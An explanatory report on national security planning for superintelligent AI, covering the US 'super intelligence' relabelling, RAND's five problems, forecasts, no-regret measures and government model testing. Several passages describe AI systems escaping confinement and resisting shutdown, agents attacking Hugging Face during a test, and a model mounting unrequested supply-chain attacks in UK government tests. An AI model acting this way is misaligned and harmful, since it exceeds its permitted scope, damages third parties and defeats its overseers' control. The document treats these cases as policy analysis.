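# How national security establishments should plan for superintelligent AI

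## What superintelligence means to security planners

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Defence and intelligence officials are interested in it because it could design weapons, break into computer networks and plan campaigns better than any human staff, and because its builders might be unable to control it. By 2025 the US Congress had discussed it in hearings. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US executive branch to call all AI "super intelligence", including the ordinary software that agencies already run, which made the vocabulary harder to follow.

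### Who plans, and what planning involves

A country's national security establishment consists of its defence ministry and armed forces, its intelligence services, the council that advises its leader on security, and the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons. In the United States these are the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), agencies such as the CIA, the National Security Council, and laboratories such as Los Alamos. Britain has close counterparts in the Ministry of Defence, MI5, MI6, GCHQ, its own National Security Council and the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Both governments have also set up civilian bodies to test advanced AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most of the public record on how such institutions think about superintelligence is American.

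National security planners forecast what a rival will be able to do and by when. They write contingency plans that assign tasks for events that may never happen, such as the loss of a satellite network. They commit money to equipment years before it arrives, and they run exercises in which officials act out a crisis to find out where their plans fail. All of this is easier for a known weapon than for superintelligent AI, because analysts can count missile silos in a photograph but can't tell from one how capable a rival's next AI model will be.

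Budgets give a fair idea of what officials mean by planning for AI. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested a dedicated AI and autonomy line for the first time, worth $13.4 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The line covers uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and submarines and the software that supports them; only $200 million of it, about 1.5 per cent, is specifically for AI and automation. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 likewise concerns existing threats. It directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of this work would help against a far more capable system, but it is different from planning for superintelligence.

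### The technical vocabulary

A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It trains them with compute, meaning chips and the processing time on them, and a large training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a spy who copied the weights onto a drive would save his government the whole cost of training.

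Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Elon Musk's joking example of failure is a strawberry-picking robot that takes its task so far that it turns the world into strawberry fields. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. For example, an AI program might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they switch off the original. The two problems are separate. A badly aligned system that its owner can shut down is a fault to repair, and it becomes an emergency only if the shutdown fails.

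Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Such a system could do the desk work of an intelligence analyst, a programmer or a contracts lawyer to a professional standard. Definitions differ, which affects policy. If two governments agreed to consult each other "once AGI exists", one might look for high exam scores and the other for the ability to do a job, so they could start consulting years apart.

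A superintelligence would go well beyond the professional standard. It might find in an afternoon a cipher weakness that a signals agency had missed for decades, and do equally well in biology and military logistics. The threshold also varies between definitions. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reserves the word for machines that surpass humans in every domain. A system that outclassed every weapons laboratory but negotiated poorly would not meet that definition, so a planner who waited for a system that did would act too late.

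An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Planners worry that it could leave governments too little time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory needs twelve months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation halves the time to the next. The intervals would be 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of generations would fit within 24 months. In practice, the intervals could not keep halving, because chips take time to manufacture and some experiments cannot be hurried. But even three or four halvings would leave a government only weeks to react to changes that used to take a year.

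### The US government's "super intelligence"

Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, where he argued that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

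The order did not change the legal meaning, because it uses "SI" for the technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) gives the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. That definition covers a spam filter and would also cover a superintelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. It singles out one provision that could matter later, which gives Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a federal definition of "super intelligence" and assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition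 of AI, though only Congress can enact such a change.

The armed services followed in October. The Navy was among the first to mandate the term, according to Simkins's *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026). The Marine Corps told personnel in a 23 October message that the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use remained the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

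On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office was formed by merging several data and AI units and became fully operational in June 2022, with the job of speeding the adoption of AI across the department (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*), and it still has that job. Its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority", but the announcement also promised that programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*). The main ones are the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and targeting, and the War Data Platform, a central data hub. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence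 Office* (2026) mentions an $821 million order for work on the data hub, including its service desk. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, adds that the new name does not mark a new technological milestone. She also found that the office's redesigned website names only two of its leaders, so outsiders now know less about who runs it.

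White House staff defend the name by saying it conveys what today's systems can really do. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) summarizes some experts' view of it as "more aspirational than accurate". For planners, the practical problem is that one label now covers both a tool for sorting supply records and a hypothetical machine that could out-think a weapons laboratory. The name of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up to coordinate federal work on AI generally, creates the same problem. The confusion has already spread abroad. In *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, the Ukrainian outlet UA.News wrote the new name as one word and quoted Stanley as promising "sovereign superintelligence", though the article also explained that no such system exists. A foreign intelligence officer who saw only the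 headline and the quotation might conclude that the United States had a project to build one, though no public evidence shows that any government has made this mistake.

The label may spread further. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge. If the rule survived, company filings would become a poorer guide to which firms are actually trying to build superintelligence.

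### How the question reached officials

Superintelligence in the technical sense came up inside the US military well before the relabelling. In 2017 Patrick Sullivan, an Army lieutenant colonel then studying at the US Army War College, published "A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War" in the college's online journal, War Room. He asked for AI to become a permanent part of national security strategy and offered five premises:

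1. Superintelligent AI is realistic.
2. Its developers will build it without limits.
3. It will emerge outside the military-industrial complex.
4. The key interests of its developers will differ from those of the state.
5. Its development will pose an existential threat to humanity.

The prediction about private industry has held up best. Sullivan reasoned that technology companies had more money than governments to spend on AI, could move ideas and people freely, and sold products that improve as more people use them. The Pentagon now depends on such firms. Palantir built Maven, as Vincent notes, and the department's GenAI.mil service gives military personnel access to commercial models. Sullivan also pointed out that if the most advanced work happens in companies, governments and militaries are unlikely to understand fully what current AI can do, let alone what it could become.

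Sullivan's account of the companies' interests was half right. He called their research "parochial (in the business sense), not patriotic" and doubted that Washington could steer it away from superintelligence. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment with Trump on monitoring and auditing advanced models. But the commitment is voluntary, as Arnold & Porter stress, which rather supports Sullivan's doubt about the state's power. He did not foresee that the government would have little wish to steer the research. Trump and his staff present the new terminology as a sign of their resolve to accelerate the technology.

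"Without limits" was too strong a description of how companies behave, since the commitment provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Sullivan's deeper claim was that no limit would hold. He argued that controlling a superintelligence would require people to write goals that stay right under all future conditions, which would take "godlike omniscience", and that a confined machine would manipulate its keepers into releasing it. He supported the claim about manipulation with a film and a television series. Better evidence on confinement has since appeared, notably the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack in August. The attack shows that barriers can fail against systems well short of superintelligence, but not that every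 barrier must fail. Sullivan's argument from omniscience does not show this either, because operators who can correct a system as they go do not need to foresee everything.

It is still unclear whether superintelligence is realistic, though fewer people would now dismiss the idea. Sullivan expected it to come from exponential growth in processing power and some form of machine self-awareness. No one has shown that self-awareness is necessary, and planners can leave it aside because a system that is very good at research and hacking is a security problem whether or not it is self-aware.

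The existential threat is the least settled of the five. Sullivan cited a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, which he conceded was informal, in which participants ranked superintelligent AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction. He argued that a machine with a harmless goal might compete with humans for resources, as in the strawberry example, or might come to see humans as a danger to its own survival. Both are possible, but he gave no way to estimate how probable either is. His case ultimately rests on the consequences of complacency, which he compared with those of being wrong about nuclear deterrence or epidemics.

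Officials were slow to pay attention to superintelligence. President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, mainly about American leadership and the safe use of AI by security agencies. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, set out five national security problems that AGI would raise. That June, witnesses discussed AGI and superintelligence before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

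### Where AI stands in late 2026

The pace of progress explains some of this attention. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. Measured progress is more modest than that forecast, but still striking. METR estimates the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, was 60 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI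 research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Of these figures, this one bears most directly on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but it is uncertain because the company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The results were less impressive in an independent trial by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which set AI agents to work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but in both cases the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results. Although the trial was very small, its results matter because systems that improve their successors without human help would need sound research judgement as well as engineering skill.

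## Why plan before the technology arrives

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could match a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of humans. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) argued that this was plausible, though he did not predict it, and that the consequences would be serious enough to justify planning. His testimony condensed a paper that he and Joel Predd had published the month before. They use "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman systems, so their five problems also cover superintelligence.

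### The five problems

A wonder weapon is a decisive military capability that AGI gives one state before others can copy or counter it. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. In a later talk, he suggested a tool that could accurately predict how complicated events will turn out. No such tools exist yet, according to *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary from the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme, which hosted him.

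Systemic shifts in power would come from armed forces using AGI on a large scale. Mitre expects it to affect old contests between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and centralised and decentralised command. Submarines, for instance, survive because the sea is large and the sounds they make are faint. If AI could pick out those sounds from ordinary ocean noise, a navy that had spent decades on quiet submarines would lose much of its advantage without anyone inventing a new weapon.

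Empowered nonexperts are people without specialist training who could develop dangerous weapons with AGI's help. Mitre describes AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step in context, for example to someone who wants to write destructive malware. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. But AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could take over some of the practical work.

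Mitre uses "artificial entity" to mean an AGI with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs. His example is a system with advanced programming skills that escapes the computers its developers confine it to and operates across the internet. If it pursued goals its developers never intended, it might do harm and resist being switched off, since it could not achieve its goals while off.

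Instability could arise before anyone has built AGI. States racing towards it have to guess how close their rivals are, and they could go to war over a wrong guess as easily as a right one. A government that believed a rival was months from a disabling cyberweapon might attack first, even if the rival's project was failing.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon finds some of the five problems more convincing than others. He thinks wonder weapons and systemic shifts are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks, mainly because nuclear-armed states could still destroy an attacker's cities. He would give more attention to empowered nonexperts and, to a lesser degree, to instability, and has no settled view on artificial entities. He also widens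 the problem of nonexperts to include mass subversion, in which small groups use AI to run influence campaigns that destroy public trust. Without that trust, a society would find it harder to act together against any danger, including those from AI.

### Invention and adoption

Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* for the view that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. For example, Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies used carriers much more effectively in the Second World War. If AGI followed that pattern, planners would need to focus on adopting it well rather than on the day it is invented.

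Several recent analyses support Horowitz's view. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which could prove unworkable. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect gains in national power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and the armed forces, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. RAND researchers draw a parallel with Britain's industrial lead, which they attribute partly to available capital and networks of engineers who experimented with new machines. Britain then needed 50 to 75 years of reforms to deal with the social effects.

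China may already be acting on this view. Experts and officials who met at the US Capitol in September 2025 observed that Beijing stresses spreading AI through existing industries, under a policy called "AI Plus", while American firms often stress breakthroughs (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, 2026).

Adoption has to begin early because it is slow. Armed forces need secure networks, enough compute and trained operators before they can use a new model well. Mitre recommends giving operators the technology now so they can experiment with it. Horowitz's point also applies less to some of the five problems than to others. A small team could use a decisive cyberweapon without reorganising an army, and an AI system that had escaped human control would not need anyone to adopt it. The historical evidence also comes from machines that could not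 help people adopt them, whereas an AGI could write the necessary software and training manuals.

### When a plan for one problem worsens another

In a 2025 RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security*, Mitre gives two examples of plans that solve one problem but worsen another. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project makes sense if the only goal is American leadership, but it might spur China to race, which would worsen instability. A moratorium until scientists can control AGI would address the danger of a rogue system, but China or another country might use the time to get ahead and weaponise the technology.

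Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Hiding all its AI work would help a government keep dangerous models from being stolen and reaching terrorists, but rivals would have to guess what it was building. Plans can also conflict over diplomacy. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can manage the misuse of AGI alone. A plan against empowered nonexperts therefore needs some help from China, while a plan for wonder weapons treats China as the opponent.

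The choice of which problems to plan for can even reverse a strategy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth in the model, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigned, so a government can't use them to predict how China would behave. But they show that a planner who leaves out the shared dangers may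 see no case for cooperation only because of that omission.

Mitre suggested that the Pentagon use the five problems as a checklist for its defence strategy. That would mean asking how each proposal to address one problem would affect the other four, and accepting that some proposals will fail.

### Planning for something ill-defined

Fearon's more basic objection is that much of this debate lacks a definition of superintelligence. He calls the usual description, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, "more of a placeholder than a definition", and doubts that anyone can do better, because people cannot describe abilities they cannot conceive of. Without a definition, he warns, discussion turns into "AGI Calvinball", after the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go.

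Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary exchange about AI taking over a country's nuclear command system. The defender disconnects the system from outside networks. The other player then supposes that the AI can brainwash or extort the system's operators or even the country's leaders, and the defender has no answer. Fearon points out that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense either, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power.

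Fearon proposes asking what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. It could not know which plan of attack a general would choose by a private coin toss, at least until the order went out. And it could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because that depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. He admits that these limits are loose, but they let planners dismiss some threats and concentrate on others.

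Planners can also define the danger by what a system does. Participants in the Capitol meeting wanted thresholds such as the ability to automate research, to operate unaided for long periods or to contribute meaningfully to military decisions. A ministry can plan for an AI system that runs a hacking campaign for a week without human help, and engineers can test whether a model can do this. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, says in *AGI Rideout* (2026) that most of his advice holds for any future AI with similar capabilities, whether or not it is a single general system.

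*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a CNAS essay published in The Dispatch, gives a weaker answer to the definitional problem. It grants that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but argues that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions. That is true, but the same argument would equally support precautions against any imaginable danger. Planners still have to say which capability concerns them, why it is plausible and what would reduce the harm.

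### Lead time, warning time and crises

Lead time is how long a protective measure takes to build. Warning time is how long a government has between convincing evidence of a danger and the danger itself. If lead time is longer than warning time, a government that waits for the evidence will finish too late. Suppose a secure data centre takes four years to build and convincing evidence arrives 18 months before the danger. A government that waited would be exposed for two and a half years. An intelligence explosion would lengthen that exposure, because it would shorten the warning without speeding up construction.

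International agreements can have especially long lead times. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that past arms control agreements with verification took years of negotiation, basic research and implementation, and he recommends starting early on AI for that reason. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to its proposed expert report for the European Council, calling for it ideally within six months to leave as much time as possible to act on it.

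The argument supports early action only on measures that take a long time to put in place. If officials can carry out a measure within days, such as disconnecting a suspect model from government networks, they can prepare the order and wait. Participants at the Capitol meeting broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. That holds for slow measures, but uncertainty is a good reason to delay spending on quick ones until more is known.

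Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that recent American governments had to improvise in crises because they had mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine wrecked Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events beforehand. A sceptic might find some support here for the view that governments make their important decisions in crises anyway and leave plans unused, but Chorev and Predd take the same events as a reason to plan.

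Chorev and Predd chose three surprises and did not compare them with crises for which a government had a plan ready. Their examples show that events overturn strategies, but not how much better a prepared government would have done. The better reply to the sceptic is that a crisis can produce money and political will overnight, but not trained staff or a finished building. *You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, an essay written for an event in early 2026, takes its title from the weeks before most governments reacted to COVID-19. It urges readers to have detailed actions ready for a moment when AI suddenly becomes the world's most important political issue.

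### Forecasts of arrival

No one knows when AGI might arrive. Mitre and Predd do not give a date in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They treat AGI as technically credible because assuming otherwise would leave the United States without ideas if it did arrive. Forecasters who give dates disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the faster estimates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the task length METR measures doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If the starting point is the 16 hours that METR listed for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person a working month about half the time by the middle of 2027, and tasks that take a working year in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation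 assumes that the trend continues and that the 16-hour figure, which is at the limit of what METR can measure, was accurate. A model that completes year-long tasks half the time would also not necessarily be superintelligent.

In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. The earlier milestone requires a single system to pass a conversation test, do well on school-level language and mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The later one requires a harder conversation test, broad exam knowledge, programming skill and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. Neither requires original research, which would matter to a weapons laboratory.

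The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much more demanding definition. Its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so planners cannot assume that it will arrive later. In another 2026 report, the institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

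A protective measure that takes four years, begun at the end of 2026, would be ready at the end of 2030. That is after the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, before its date for a general system, and about two decades before the experts' median forecast for AGI. The forecasts therefore do not settle whether the measure would be ready in time. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, sensibly advises governments to prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Governments can prepare for a possibility without spending as if it were certain, and how much to spend depends on the cost of the measure.

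### What early action is worth

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would reduce the loss from a danger from 100 to 80. It saves 20 if the danger materialises, so its expected saving is 20 times the probability of the danger. The measure is therefore worth taking if that probability is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected saving is 2 and the expected net gain is 1.

Suppose that a signal always precedes the danger and never appears falsely. If it comes early enough to complete the measure, a government can wait and pay only when the signal appears. If the danger has a 10 per cent probability, waiting is worth 10 per cent of 19 (the saving of 20 less the cost of 1), or 1.9, compared with a gain of 1 from acting at once. If the signal comes too late to complete the measure, waiting is worth nothing. The case for acting early therefore depends on the warning being too short to complete the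 measure. Better warning would also be valuable because it would let governments postpone some expensive decisions.

A small increase in the risk of war can cancel the gain from early action. Suppose a war would also cause a loss of 100. If the measure alarms a rival and raises the probability of war by one percentage point, it adds an expected loss of 1, which cancels the whole net gain at a 10 per cent danger. At a 20 per cent danger the net gain is 3, so the measure could raise the probability of war by up to three points before it did more harm than good. No intelligence service can estimate the effect of a defence programme on the chance of war that precisely. If rivals will see and fear a measure, such as a crash programme that might provoke a race, a government may not even know whether it would do more good than harm.

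The same calculation helps to assess the objection that planning for superintelligence takes attention from present threats. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some people consider AGI too incoherent an idea, or too distant, to deserve sustained attention from policymakers now. If a plan takes a ministry's few AI specialists away from defending its networks against today's hackers, its cost might be 2 instead of 1, and the probability of the danger would have to exceed 10 per cent for the plan to be worthwhile. But the objection has little force against measures that use the same specialists to deal with both current and future systems. The federation also describes existing US efforts as largely directed at today's AI, so planning for superintelligence does not yet seem to be displacing much other work.

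### No-regret measures

A no-regret measure is worth taking whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. In the example, it must have some other benefit worth more than 1, so that it is worthwhile even when the probability of the danger is zero. It must also add almost nothing to the risk of war or any other serious harm. People often use the label more loosely, for anything that seems prudent.

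Independent testing of advanced models meets the strict standard best. Governments already buy AI systems and need to find out how those systems fail without relying on the seller, and the July attack on Hugging Face showed that current models can cause trouble on their own. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on a series of tabletop games, also recommends that governments build this testing capacity. The main constraint is that specialists are scarce. Agreed capability thresholds take fewer resources and also meet the standard, provided that crossing one obliges somebody to act.

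Sharing information with AI developers would help with ordinary security incidents as well as future ones, so it is also worth doing now if officials can protect what they receive. A badly guarded collection of every laboratory's weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Cooperation with allies in the chip supply chain has clear uses today, though Beijing might see it as the start of a bloc.

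The Federation of American Scientists lists a new coordination centre for AI risk, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center, among the options arising from the meeting. This is harder to justify as a no-regret measure. Fragmented agencies respond badly to fast-moving threats, but reorganising them takes time and money however AI develops, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force already has a coordinating role. A small team with authority to call the agencies together would be easier to disband if it proved unnecessary.

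Contingency plans and exercises are usually no-regret measures because they are cheap and can include incidents that might happen this year, but this also depends on their subject. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise could expose bad ideas before a president tried them, but if news of it leaked, Chinese officials might think the United States was preparing to attack. CNAS also advises preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology in case China gets it first, which would be useful mainly if that happened. CNAS does not present these proposals as no-regret measures, and a government would need to justify each separately.

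RAND (2026) proposes making resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy, and criticises the present approach as "wait-and-see". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise gives priority to measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. For example, a hospital that can work without its computer network is better off after any cyberattack, whoever or whatever launched it. Resilience may also bring a competitive benefit. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes scenarios in which even modest advantages in resilience could become decisive over time, because AI accidents would do less damage to resilient countries. These are scenarios, not measurements, so they can't show how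 much to spend on resilience. A government could still overspend, since a hospital's second backup generator is worth much more than its tenth.

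## How governments can judge AI progress and get early warning

A government can safely postpone an expensive precaution only if a reliable warning will arrive early enough for it to complete the precaution in time. This requires people to collect evidence about AI, analysts to interpret it, thresholds that oblige someone to act, and a rule about whom to tell. The United States built parts of such a system in 2026, but most of them depend on AI companies cooperating voluntarily.

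### What governments collect

Companies know their own models best and usually see trouble first, but they are often slow to report it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These reports reach federal agencies only if the state passes them on. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026)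 describes proposed federal legislation that would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

Chips and electricity are harder to hide than test results. Suppose satellite photographs of substations and cooling equipment suggest that a data centre can draw 300 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. The site can then run at most 200,000 chips, which limits how large a training run it could support. The photographs don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether a new training method is getting more from the same chips. A government that tracks construction can therefore learn a year or two ahead that a rival will be able to train a larger model, but not how good that model will be.

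Intelligence services can look for changes in how a foreign laboratory behaves, such as travel bans on its researchers or chip deliveries to a military site. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb partly because papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals. Missing papers would be weaker evidence today, since AI companies also withhold research for commercial reasons.

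Employees may know things that no test or photograph would reveal. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical laboratory whose newest model has sped up its AI research tenfold. Some staff expect the company to let the model do research that endangers national security, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Legal protection would help with part of this problem. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime, but these employees might be reporting something that is dangerous and legal. California law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and senators introduced a federal whistleblower bill in 2025.

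### What CAISI and UK AISI test

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It runs unclassified tests of abilities that matter to national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and it also evaluates foreign models. UK AISI, part of Britain's science and technology department, does similar work and also studies how easily users can defeat a model's safeguards and whether a model might escape its operators' control. In a typical hacking test, researchers give a model a goal inside an isolated copy of a computer network, repeat the test many times and count how often the model succeeds.

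UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, before its release and with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a victim will later install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The test was a simulation, so the figure doesn't predict how often Astra would attack a real company, and customers get the model with its filters on. But the more than fourfold rise between models is a useful warning because it concerns behaviour as well as skill. The result became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra.

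Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. UK AISI's access to Astra shows that companies do share unreleased models, sometimes in a form that customers never see, but each company decides which model to share and when. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), sets the terms. Developers may ask officials to assess a model still under development. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to design new ones for unexpected abilities.

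The order's largest gap is models that a company keeps for its own use. Such a model may never have a release date, so nothing in the order determines when officials should see it. Yet an intelligence explosion would probably begin with internal models, because laboratories would use them to build their successors. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

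### From evidence to a decision

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director uses a classified set of tests and consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass them and for rivals to learn what worries Washington. It also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

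The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen or automate AI research but was mediocre at breaking into networks would fall below it. Crossing it also has limited consequences. Officials and the developer can choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early so they can find weaknesses in their own systems. But the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement, so the developer may release the model whatever the tests find.

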